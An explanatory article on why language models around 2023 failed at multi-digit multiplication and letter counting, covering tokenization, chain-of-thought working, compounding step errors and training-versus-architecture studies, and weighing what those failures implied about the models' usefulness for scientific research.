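# Arithmetic and spelling failures of language models in 2023, and what they were taken to show about scientific usefulness

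## What were language models failing at in 2023, and what did it have to do with science?

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model, which is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), released on 14 March with the model, it scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing test for lawyers in most American states. That is a passing score. Within months, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) reported in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 got about four in ten answers wrong when multiplying pairs of three-digit numbers, which schoolchildren learn to do on paper. Other researchers found GPT-4 and its predecessor miscounting letters and misplacing them within words.

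In 2023, language models still gave wrong answers to some tasks that most educated people find easy. These failures mattered more because, by the end of the year, some scientists were using the models every day to edit drafts, write code and summarise papers. In *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?*, Binz, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) noted that the best models still failed to multiply two four-digit numbers, and called such flaws "especially concerning" for anyone who meant to use the models in research. Some researchers and commentators went further and took the failures as evidence that the models could do little serious scientific work.

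The contrast depends on exam scores that were less even than the headlines suggested. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored at about the 90th percentile on the bar exam and at the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE (an American test for admission to graduate school), and earned the top grade on Advanced Placement biology. In the same table, GPT-4 was below the 5th percentile in competitive programming. It scored 60 out of 150 on the AMC 12, a mathematics contest for the last years of high school, and only 30 on the AMC 10, the easier paper for younger pupils. A blank AMC 10 answer sheet scores 37.5 because unanswered questions earn partial credit.

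GPT-4's reported bar exam rank was also too high. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* explained that OpenAI's comparison group leaned towards people who had already failed the exam at least once. GPT-4 still passed, but Martinez's reanalysis, as summarised in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), put it at the 68th percentile of July test-takers and the 45th among qualified attorneys.

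OpenAI's launch page for GPT-4 conceded that the model sometimes made "simple reasoning errors which do not seem to comport with competence" in many fields. The pattern predated GPT-4. In late 2022, about a week after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, the newsletter article *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* described the chatbot's output as veering between "stunningly brilliant and mind-numbingly stupid".

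### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model can be bad at multiplication even though the computer running it correctly performs billions of multiplications every second. The computer uses those multiplications to work out which piece of text should come next, and it processes the multiplication in the user's question only as text.

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers show it an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the internet, and adjust the numbers until it gets good at predicting how each passage continues. In a shorter second phase, people rate sample answers and the developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. OpenAI found that this second phase did little for GPT-4's exam scores, so the abilities those exams measured came mainly from learning to predict text.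 In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) therefore argued that a model doing mathematics is best seen as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems".

The pieces of text are called tokens, and each can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a group of digits. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb that a token of English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. A model might receive "strawberry" as "straw" and "berry". To produce an answer, the network uses all the text so far to assign a probability to every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text until the answer is complete. In the basic form of this process, the program never revises a token it has already added.

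This is why it matters whether a model answers at once or writes out its working. Suppose a user asks for only the result of 347 × 682. The model has to begin with the leading digits of 236,654, which a person with a pencil would get last because they depend on what carries over from the columns to the right. If the model instead first writes 347 × 600 = 208,200, then 347 × 80 = 27,760 and 347 × 2 = 694, each line becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next, and only an addition remains.

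Papers call such working a scratchpad or a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that a few worked examples in the user's request were enough to make large models write out their own working, and pointed out that this lets a model use more computation on problems with more steps. The gain could be large. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) records a rise from 16% to 47% on a set of school mathematics problems. In 2023 users mostly had to ask for working themselves. Since late 2024 developers have also sold reasoning models, trained largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that succeed) to write long working before every answer. The user may never see this working, which OpenAI counts as "internal reasoning tokens", separately from the text of the reply.

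Another way around the difficulty is tool use, which spares the model from calculating at all. The developer connects the model to a calculator, a search engine, a proof checker or a program that runs code. The model writes a request, the tool carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as text. FastML describes how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, working inside a code editor, responded to a letter-counting question with a short Python script, without being asked for one. The script counts correctly every time, regardless of what the model would have answered on its own.

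Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Two appear constantly in the papers of 2023. MMLU consists of some 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems, and GPT-4 scored 92.0%. For the GSM8K test, OpenAI showed the model five worked examples and had it write out its working. OpenAI had also included part of the benchmark's practice material in the model's training. The poor multiplication score comes from questions asked without any examples, so the two results differ in test conditions as well as in task.

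### Which models, and when

Much of the dispute turns on dates, since people have often quoted a failure of one model against a later one. These are the models that matter most here:

- **GPT-3.5**, November 2022. OpenAI's model behind the first version of ChatGPT.
- **GPT-4**, March 2023. The strongest public model for most of that year, and the one that most of the 2023 papers tested.
- **GPT-4o**, May 2024. A successor to GPT-4 that still answered without a long stretch of hidden working.
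- **o1**, September 2024. The first widely used reasoning model. Liang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT Can't Count How Many Rs in Strawberry*, dates its preview version to 12 September.
- **o3**, April 2025, and **GPT-5**, August 2025. OpenAI's next reasoning model, and then a system that either replies quickly or works at length, depending on the question.
- **GPT-6.2 Astra** from OpenAI, **Claude Fable 5.2** from Anthropic and **Gemini 4** from Google. The strongest public models as of December 2026.

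The best-known simple failure comes from 2024 rather than 2023. Chatbots asked how many r's there are in "strawberry" answered two. On 10 August, the blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024) discussed a viral screenshot in which ChatGPT found one r in "straw" and two in "berry", added them up to three, and still insisted that the whole word had two. TechCrunch's *Why AI can't spell 'strawberry'* (2024) reported the same wrong count from GPT-4o and Claude on 27 August. A day later the linguistics blog Language Log collected more cases, including a screenshot that its owner used as an argument, showing it to everyone who mentioned "using AI for anything". In *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) called the example the internet's "canonical example" of strange AI failures and wrote that most models of that generation miscounted letters in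 about half of all attempts.

In early 2023, *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (Borji, 2023) reported that ChatGPT, when asked where the "o" is in "strengths", placed it between the "e" and the "n", as the sixth letter, although the word has no "o". In September, McCoy and colleagues published a case in which GPT-4 counted 29 letters as 30. People who based arguments on spelling failures in 2023 were relying on examples like these.

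### From a wrong answer to a verdict on science

People who moved from such failures to a judgement about research seldom wrote out every step. Written out, the inference looks like this:

1. The model fails a simple task, such as multiplying two three-digit numbers or counting letters.
2. Whoever fails a task that simple lacks a basic ability: to calculate, to count, or more generally to follow a rule through several steps.
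3. Scientific work needs that ability.
4. So the model will be of little use in science.

Premise 1 has to be tested by measurement, and a claim of this kind is complete only if it specifies the model, the wording of the question, the number of attempts, and whether the model could write out its working or use a tool.

Premise 2 is about what a failure reveals, and it extends to machines a rule that teachers and employers apply to people. Arkoudas (2023) applied the rule openly in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*. He wrote that if a person made GPT-4's mistakes, and kept making them under questioning, he would conclude "without any hesitation that they cannot reason", however well that person did elsewhere. He would suspect that the good answers came from rote memory or cheating.

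Premise 3 is about science, which includes many activities, and checking a long derivation requires different abilities from finding a relevant paper or tidying a paragraph. The word "needs" in the premise can also mean either that the model itself must have the ability or that someone or something in the laboratory must.

The word "use" in the conclusion is also vague. A reasonable standard is whether a model helps researchers get correct results they would otherwise have missed or reached later, after accounting for the effort of checking its output. For example, a model that is right nine times in ten saves no time if finding the wrong answer takes longer than doing the work by hand.

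Someone who accepts all three premises still has to decide which models the conclusion covers. In its narrowest form, the conclusion is that GPT-4, as sold in 2023, was unfit for serious scientific work. Most of Arkoudas's paper keeps to this claim. He wrote about the best model "at this time", set aside the debate over language models in general, and had little doubt that their performance would keep improving. Tests of GPT-4 can settle the narrow claim, but only for GPT-4.

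Dziri and colleagues argued that the transformer, the network design used in nearly all language models, may itself limit how well a model can handle tasks that require many dependent steps "out-of-the-box". Such a claim needs a reason to think that the fault lies in the design or the training method, so that a larger or better-trained model would share it, and a list of wrong answers doesn't provide one. Dziri and colleagues offered both experiments and a theoretical argument. Their claim concerns transformers used on their own. They also suggested pairing transformers with separate planning modules, and the combined system may not share this limit.

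A prediction that language models will not become useful to science is also a prediction about what developers will do next, including changes after which the term "language model" may no longer fit well. Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West made roughly this kind of forecast in their contribution to the article by Binz and colleagues. They wrote that machine-aided science would rely on a collection of small models, each designed for a specific task, and not on one general language model. Their main reason was their view that language models capture the forms of words and not their meaning, and failed multiplication was not part of their argument.

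Even a careful writer can confuse these conclusions. Near the end of his paper, Arkoudas wrote that because GPT-4, the most advanced system, could not tell left from right, it was "at best comically premature" to call for institutions to protect humanity from it "or its descendants". He had tested GPT-4 on 21 problems, but could not test its descendants, which did not yet exist.

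## How badly did 2023 models do arithmetic, and why?

Language models in 2023 multiplied very small numbers almost perfectly but became unreliable as the numbers grew. Dziri and colleagues tested them between January and May of that year, with 500 questions per task. ChatGPT gave the right product for 55% of pairs of three-digit numbers, and GPT-4 for 59%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero as the factors approached five digits each. Including a few solved examples in the prompt made little difference.

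The study tested models on multiplication and two other tasks that also have to be solved in small steps. One was a logic puzzle about a row of houses, in which the solver uses clues such as "Arnold is in the third house" to work out who lives where and which car each person drives. The other was to pick numbers from a list so that their total is as high as possible and no two are next to each other in the list. From 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5. Accuracy fell in the same way on all three tasks as the problems got larger.

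Dziri and colleagues compared the difficulty of such different problems by drawing each one as a computation graph. Every value in the calculation is a point, and arrows lead to it from the values it depends on. For 7 × 49, the starting points are the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so the solver writes 3 and carries 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, and the carried 6 makes it 34, so the solver writes 4 and carries 3. Joining the digits gives 343. The longest chain of arrows runs through 63, 6, 34 and 4 to 343, and a mistake at 63 can make every value after it wrong. Multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25 single-digit multiplications, plus the additions.

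Dziri and colleagues tested whether the models failed because they had seen too few multiplications. They used GPT-3, an older OpenAI model that they could fine-tune (train further on a narrow set of examples). The training set had about 1.8 million products, covering every size up to three digits by three and four digits by two. The fine-tuned model was almost perfect on held-back problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones. Fine-tuning on written-out working gave the same pattern, as did two much longer training runs that together cost $90,000.

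The near-perfect half of that result is less impressive than it sounds, because there are only 810,000 products of two three-digit numbers and the training set included most of them. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the model was matching fragments of calculations from its training data and had not learned the general rule. Their best evidence is that correct answers tended to involve partial calculations that were common in that data. They also tested four-digit by two-digit products, a size missing from the training examples with working. Of the correct final answers, 82.3% came with at least one mistake in the working, which suggests that the model was copying answers instead of calculating them. But the researchers had no access to the model's internals, and they acknowledged that they could establish only correlations.

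### One wrong product, digit by digit

In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas asked GPT-4 to choose two numbers between 1381 and 1453 and multiply them. He let the model choose the numbers so that it would be less likely to repeat a memorised answer. It chose 1405 and 1421 and gave the product as 1,996,025. The correct product is 1,996,505, so the answer was off by 480, or about 0.024%.

The table works through the product by the school method, starting from the ones. Each total includes the carry from the row above.

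| Place | Digit products to add | Total with carry | Correct digit | GPT-4's digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 5×1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tens | 0×1 + 5×2 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Hundreds | 4×1 + 0×2 + 5×4 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Thousands | 1×1 + 4×2 + 0×4 + 5×1 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Ten thousands | 1×2 + 4×4 + 0×1 | 19 | 9 | 9 |
| Hundred thousands | 1×4 + 4×1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Millions | 1×1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4 got the first four digits and the last one right, but the two in between wrong. The last digit is easy because it depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and 5 × 1 is 5. The leading digits can be estimated, since 1400 × 1420 is 1,988,000, which is close to the answer. The hundreds digit has no such shortcut because it depends on the last three digits of both factors and on a carry. Changing 1405 to 1415 makes the product 2,010,715, which differs from the original in every digit except the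 last.

Dziri and colleagues put numbers on this with a measure called relative information gain. It is the share of the uncertainty about an output digit that disappears once one knows certain input digits:

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the output digit Y, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the input digits X are known. A value of 1 means that the input digits fully determine the output digit, and 0 means that they give no information about it. For two four-digit factors, the two last digits give a value of 1 for the last digit of the product, and the two first digits give 0.79 for its first digit. The same pairs give only about 0.10 for the second-to-last digit and 0.09 for the second. For the middle digits, the researchers list no pair of input digits that reaches 0.01. A model that has learned only the easy patterns will therefore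 produce answers with the right length, beginning and ending.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, found the same pattern when they trained two open models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, to multiply three- to five-digit numbers. Accuracy was above 95% on the first and last digits of the answer but fell to about 10% in the middle, no better than random guessing.

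Models don't always get the easy digits right, though. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, tested Llama 2 and Mistral, two families of small open models from 2023, without any such training. Asked for 592 × 392, which is 232,064, the Llama models confidently began with the correct 2. They ended with the correct 4 in only about a fifth of samples, although that digit is just the product 2 × 2. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that the models get the first digit from an estimate such as 600 × 400. Estimating can't work in general, because the first digit sometimes depends on the last digit of a factor.

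### Numbers in pieces

GPT-4's incorrect answer, 1,996,025, had one wrong token out of three. According to *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. The correct answer, 1,996,505, therefore becomes the tokens 199, 650 and 5, whereas GPT-4 produced 199, 602 and 5.

Cutting numbers into tokens from the left is awkward for arithmetic, because it puts digits of different value into matching positions. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the first tokens of the two numbers being added are 830 and 352, which count tens of thousands. But the first token of the answer is 118, which counts hundreds of thousands, because the answer is one digit longer. With commas, as in 8,302,080, the groups start from the right, so they line up by place value.

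Singh and Strouse asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to add numbers of seven to nine digits, giving eight solved examples each time. Writing the numbers with commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as a # sign, worked about as well, so the familiarity of commas does not explain the benefit. Accuracy was lowest when the answer was longer than either number. On these sums, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25% of the time without commas, and nearly all its wrong answers had three correct digits followed by a wrong fourth, the first digit of the answer's second token. The number of carries, which makes such sums hard for people, had no clear effect.

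In 2023, a user could remove most addition errors by changing how the numbers were written, so a test that ignored this partly measured the effect of number formatting. Tokenization explains much less of the difficulty with multiplication. Dziri and colleagues trained a smaller model, GPT2-XL, from scratch on 90 million products with one token for every digit, and it still failed to multiply three-digit numbers. Deng and colleagues also separated the digits, and the middle of the answer was still wrong.

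### Teaching the method in the request

Another remedy was to spell out every step of the procedure in the prompt, whereas ordinary chain-of-thought examples leave some steps for the model to fill in. *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (2022) reported that with such a prompt for addition, accuracy stayed nearly perfect on sums of up to 19 digits, beyond which the model began to run out of room for text. Accuracy on the long sums was far lower with plain solved examples or ordinary chain-of-thought examples.

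In *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication*, an August 2023 post on a statistics blog, Bob tried something similar with GPT-4. He gave it the multiplication table for single digits and showed it how to split numbers by place value, so that 423 × 567 becomes (400 + 20 + 3) × (500 + 60 + 7). GPT-4 then wrote out the nine smaller products, added them one at a time and reached 239,841, which is correct. It also got 2357 × 15 right. With two four-digit numbers, it split the factors and found the 16 smaller products correctly but added them up incorrectly.

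These were a handful of trials by one user, so they give no success rate. Bob withdrew the claim that GPT-4 could not do four-digit products, because he had shown only that his own request had not got it to do them. He also passed on two other tips, which were to put spaces between the digits and to write the ones digit first. Writing the ones first lets the model produce the answer in the order the carries arise. Dziri and colleagues found much the same limit in their larger test. Examples with full working raised GPT-4's accuracy on most sizes of problem, but it still fell to zero as the problems grew.

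### How small errors add up

Writing out the working in many steps helps because each step is easy, but every added step is another chance to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, it gets all of 20 steps right 67% of the time (0.98²⁰) and all of 50 steps right 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Bob's method for multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 multiplications and 15 additions. At 98% per step, a model would get all 31 right in 53% of attempts.

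This is the basis of Dziri and colleagues' theoretical argument about the limits of transformers. They treated two cases. In one, the task consists of *n* separate applications of the same operation, each with error probability ε, and the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. In the other, each step takes the previous result as its input. Here they allowed for a probability *c* that a calculation which has gone wrong returns to the right value at the next step. The chance of a correct result after many steps then settles at no more than

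c / (c + ε)

They assumed that *c* was far smaller than ε, because a calculation that continues from a wrong number will seldom reach the right one by luck. Under that assumption, the limit is close to zero. GPT-4's written working was consistent with this, since its wrong values came more often from a correct step applied to an earlier mistake than from a new mistake.

The argument depends on two assumptions, that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. The second was reasonable for a model that wrote each line once and never revised it, but it fails if the model goes back and checks. If ε is still 2% but a wrong calculation has an 18% chance of repair at each step, the formula gives 0.18 / 0.20, so the result is right 90% of the time however long the calculation runs.

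It is also doubtful that errors are independent. Gambardella and colleagues gave their models all the correct earlier digits of a product and asked only for the last one. On products of two five-digit numbers, this raised the average probability that the larger Llama 2 model assigned to the correct last digit from 0.13 to 0.43. The last digit does not depend on the earlier ones, so a wrong digit must have made the model worse at a separate and trivial task, which makes errors cluster. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that errors also differ in importance, because the correctness of a long text depends on a few decisive tokens and most of the others carry little risk.

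Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested the simple formula on about 200,000 requests to three newer reasoning models, covering eight repetitive tasks including arithmetic. The formula fit poorly. Accuracy stayed near 100% on short tasks and then declined, but eventually more slowly than (1 − ε)ⁿ. They trace the errors to small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer picks out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. These inaccuracies build up until the model outputs a wrong token. On this account, a long calculation can fail even though the network can represent the right procedure, which is a milder diagnosis than that of Dziri and colleagues. They also propose their own formula, but it failed completely on one of the tasks.

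The clearest exception to the argument is a system designed around it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. At 98% accuracy per move, a single run would almost certainly make an error within a few hundred moves.

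Their system gave each move to a fresh call of a language model and asked repeatedly until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p* and there is one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.98 and a lead of five votes, the vote picks the wrong move about 3.5 times in a billion. A million moves in a row would then all be correct more than 99% of the time. The system completed the whole puzzle without an error, using fairly small, non-reasoning models.

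This kind of voting requires the task to be divided into steps beforehand, as the researchers had done, and the right answer to be the most likely one at every step. Repeated samples also have to go wrong in different ways, because a mistake the model makes every time will win the vote. Finding the steps may take most of the effort in a long physics derivation. Still, the result shows that a fixed error rate per step doesn't by itself limit how long a calculation can be.

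### Training or architecture?

None of this explains why a network with billions of parameters fails to learn four-digit multiplication. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed answer in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, a study led from the University of Chicago. They trained very small, two-layer transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without written working. They wrote the numbers with the ones digit first and gave each digit its own token, so neither awkward tokens nor the order of the carries made the task harder.

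Standard training adjusts a network to predict the answers to example questions digit by digit. A network trained this way got less than 1% of products right, although it got about 81% of individual digits right. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest one almost immediately, then the third-lowest, but never learned the four in the middle. A larger network with 12 layers did no better.

The researchers then compared this failure with a network of the same design that succeeded. Its training examples at first included the full working, but a few more tokens of it were removed at each stage until only the question and answer were left. This network solved 100% of new problems. The researchers found that it had learned to compute products of pairs of digits, store them at earlier positions in the text and fetch the ones it needed for each digit of the answer. The network that failed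 had not learned to do this for the middle digits.

This suggested a simpler fix. Bai and colleagues went back to standard training without written-out steps, but had the network also predict the running sum for each column as it produced each digit of the answer. These sums are listed under "Total with carry" in the table above, starting 5, 10, 25, 16 for 1405 × 1421. Each sum contains everything needed for the next step, because its last digit goes into the answer and the rest is the carry. With this addition, the two-layer network got 99% of products right.

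The networks that failed and those that succeeded had the same architecture, so for products of this size the training caused the failures. Memorization can't explain the success, because the training set had only 80,800 examples, about one in a thousand of the 81 million possible products. With standard training, the network learned only the easy digits, because training on questions and answers alone did not lead it to learn the intermediate sums.

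*Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a University of Chicago press article, makes two broader claims that the study does not support. It says that "even state-of-the-art systems" fail at four-digit multiplication, and that they fail because they lack an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate results. Bai and colleagues experimented on tiny networks, and they note in a footnote that some recent commercial models do solve such problems, possibly by using tools. They also cite earlier work in which a model with 2 billion parameters reached 95% accuracy after fine-tuning, so even standard methods did not always fail.

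Architecture matters more when the numbers are longer than those in training. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes the usual explanation that multiplication is hard because distant digits affect one another. When multiplication is worked out on paper, every step involves only neighbouring digits. Wei arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a two-dimensional grid and trained a network with just 321 parameters to update each cell from the cells around it. After training on numbers of two to six binary digits, the network multiplied every tested pair correctly, including numbers with 4,096 binary digits.

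In that set-up, the grid already contained the digit products and the training showed the correct next state for every step, so the network only had to learn how to move and carry. Transformers given the same help learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids, much as the fine-tuned GPT-3 had failed on larger numbers. Better training can therefore teach a transformer to multiply numbers of a given length, but a method that works for any length seems to need something more, such as a different design, writing out the intermediate steps or a calculator.

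## Why could models that wrote fluent English not spell or count letters?

When a user types "How many R's are in strawberry?", GPT-4o receives eight numbers: 5299, 1991, 460, 885, 553, 306, 101830 and 30. Each number identifies a token, and 101830 stands for the whole word "strawberry" with the space before it. *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this example to explain why the question is harder than it looks. The number 101830 doesn't show which letters are in the word or how many times each appears.

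The number of tokens in "strawberry" depends on how it is written. Without a leading space it becomes three tokens, and in capitals four. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly lists the three as "str", "raw" and "berry", which together spell "strrawberry" and contain four r's.

Developers accept this drawback because tokens save computation. In an example from Conde and colleagues, a short answer takes 6 runs of the network with tokens but would take 25 with single letters. But a larger vocabulary makes each prediction harder, so developers choose a compromise between letters and whole words. GPT-4o's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens. Developers usually build such a vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly joining the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large sample of text. Common strings therefore become single tokens,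 whether or not they are words.

### How a model learns spellings it never receives

The network converts each token number into an embedding, a long list of numbers that training adjusts. These lists come to hold some information about spelling. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (Itzhak and Levy, 2021) found that the embeddings of two older models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, held enough information to spell up to a third of their vocabularies correctly, although neither model had received the letters alongside the tokens.

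In *What do tokens know about their characters*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) trained a small separate network, called a probe, to tell from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter, such as the t in "star". In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) repeated this but compared tokens of equal length, because long tokens contain more letters and a probe could otherwise do well just by detecting length. Guessing would score 50% on this test. The probe scored 75.5% on GPT-2 and 84.0% on GPT-J, a larger model. On a small model that Sato and Sasano trained themselves, it scored 80.4% for tokens of up to three letters but only 62.3% for those of seven or more.

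Some of what models learn about spelling comes from text in which people spell words out. More of it is indirect. Typing errors, capitals and unusual spacing break a familiar word into different tokens, and a model that learns to treat these versions as the same word picks up hints about its letters. Grammar also helps, since many English adverbs end in y.

Sato and Sasano measured such clues by removing them from the training text. In one version they replaced each token with its own fixed random string, so that "dreams" and "dreaming" no longer looked alike. The probe's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 53.8%. In another version they replaced every letter with a newly chosen random one, which left no language in the text, and the probe still scored 58.2%. The remaining information came from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because its rules make some sequences of tokens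 more likely than others. When Sato and Sasano used whole words as tokens, accuracy on the random text dropped to 50%.

Knowledge gathered this way is patchy. The LessWrong post describes a rare token in GPT-4o's vocabulary, "riedenheit", which is a fragment of German words such as "Zufriedenheit" (contentment). ChatGPT misspelled it once but spelled it correctly when asked "Can you spell 'riedenheit' letter-by-letter?" It could not write the fragment backwards. The post suggests that training text may contain many words spelled forwards and few spelled backwards, though a handful of trials can't establish that.

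McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three other models a spelling test before asking them to manipulate letters, and concluded that all five had reliably learned how their tokens are spelled. The models still did badly on many of the letter tasks, so ignorance of spelling is not the main reason the larger models fail.

### Likely answers and unlikely ones

McCoy and colleagues predicted where the models would fail from what training rewards, namely guessing the next piece of internet text. They reasoned from Bayes' rule, which says that the probability of an output given an input is proportional to a product:

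P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?". Only one sentence fits a given coded message, so how common that sentence is in ordinary writing should make no difference. But a network estimates the fit imperfectly, which leaves several candidates possible, and it tends to choose the more common one.

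This gave three predictions. Accuracy should be higher when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, and also when the task itself is common in training text, because practice improves the first estimate. The likelihood of the input should matter less often. The researchers tested the five models on 11 tasks. These are some of GPT-4's results:

| Task | Common case | Rare case |
|---|---|---|
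| Decode a shift of 13 | 51% when the answer is a likely sentence | 13% when it is an unlikely one |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% when the answer is a likely sentence | 53% when it is an unlikely one |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% when the answer is a likely sentence | 2% when it is an unlikely one |
| Decode other shifts | 50% or more for shifts of 1 and 3 | under 3% for every shift except 1, 3 and 13 |
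| Translate into Pig Latin, a children's word game | 42% for the most common version | 23% for a rare version |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | 21% for a likely sentence | 11% for an unlikely one |

The researchers made the unlikely sentences by shuffling words, which gave strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Shifting each letter by 13 places in the alphabet is common online because puzzle forums use it to hide hints. A shift of 12 is no harder for a person who knows the method, but it is over 100 times rarer in web text.

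The wrong answers also fit this explanation. GPT-4 decoded a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons" as saying that they "were changed". When given a message encoded with a shift of 10, it produced "To be or not to be". When the models counted the words in lists of up to 100, they were often most accurate at multiples of ten, the numbers people write most. GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how common a number is in text (a rank correlation of 0.84) than with how large it is (0.70). The same bias towards round numbers would explain why it counted 29 letters as 30.

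Tokenization can't explain all of these failures. Reversing a list of words requires no knowledge of letters, yet GPT-4's accuracy fell by almost half when the correct answer was an unlikely sentence rather than a likely one.

McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some cases are harder than others for these models, not that any were impossible. In most of their tests, they asked for answers without step-by-step working. GPT-4 did much better on ciphers when they asked it to work step by step, although it still favoured common shifts and likely sentences. Claude 3 was also good at some rare shifts, so the models differed in how much they depended on familiar cases.

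### Testing the rival explanations

By 2024, researchers and commentators had offered several explanations for bad letter counting. Each one suggests a different remedy.

| Explanation | What should help if it is right |
|---|---|
| Tokens hide the letters | Giving the model separate letters |
| The transformer architecture limits counting | A larger or different network |
| Training text says too little about letters | More examples of letter tasks |
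| The model answers without writing out the steps | Asking it to spell the word first |

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested all four ideas. They asked GPT-4o and eight smaller open models about random English words: how often a given letter occurred, whether a string was part of the word, how many letters the word had, and how many of those were distinct. GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly in 82.4% of 500 words. The open models did so in between 27.2% and 60.8%.

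Xu and Ma tested the token explanation by putting dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, and by forcing the tokenizer to pass on each letter separately. Neither change helped consistently, and some models got worse, so they concluded that tokens were not the cause. In the addition problems, by contrast, commas removed most of GPT-4's errors.

That conclusion is too strong, because the models had learned language from ordinary tokens and received separate letters only during the test. A commenter on the LessWrong post compared this to operating on a person born blind, who doesn't see normally right after surgery. The experiment shows that supplying letters late is not enough, but a model trained on letters from the start might behave differently.

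Other researchers also disagree about the role of tokens. *StringLLM* (2024) attributes models' lack of a basic grasp of character strings to tokens. *CharBench* (2025), a benchmark of letter tasks, found that neither of two token-related factors played a significant role in accuracy, and that other properties mattered more. But comparing words cannot settle whether tokens cause the errors, because the models receive every word as tokens.

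To test whether models lacked training with letters, Xu and Ma gave them film reviews written out letter by letter and asked whether the reviewer had liked the film. Accuracy fell only slightly, so they rejected that explanation. But the test relied on recognising words from their letters, and letter counting depends on the reverse skill of recovering the letters from a word.

Fine-tuning gives better evidence, and it suggests that examples matter. Conde and colleagues asked GPT-4o to count the r's in 7,790 words, and it got 15.25% of them wrong. After they trained it on a different set of 7,790 words, the error rate fell to 0.74%. Errors in counting m's also fell, from 11.77% to 1.60%, but errors in counting a's hardly changed, at about 13%. Xu and Ma likewise raised the accuracy of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, from 34.6% to 70.4% by training it to count a given letter. Its accuracy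 at counting how many different letters a word contains then fell from 57.8% to 35.0%. Narrow learning of this kind may be why leading models in November 2025 could answer the strawberry question but, as *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reported, still made errors on misspelled versions of it.

Xu and Ma tested an architectural explanation based on a theoretical argument that a transformer's size limits how many different letters it can keep count of. They varied the number of different letters in words of the same length, which had no clear effect on GPT-4o or Llama 3. Both models did worse as words grew beyond ten letters. These results count against that argument, but not against every possible limit of transformers.

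Asking models to reason before answering had the clearest effect. It helped on all four tasks and brought GPT-4o's accuracy close to 100%. When asked directly how many a's are in "confusable", Llama 3 answered two, but when told to reason first, it wrote "c-o-n-f-u-s-a-b-l-e" and answered one. Similarly, models specialised in programming failed when asked in plain words but solved the tasks perfectly when asked for a Python program.

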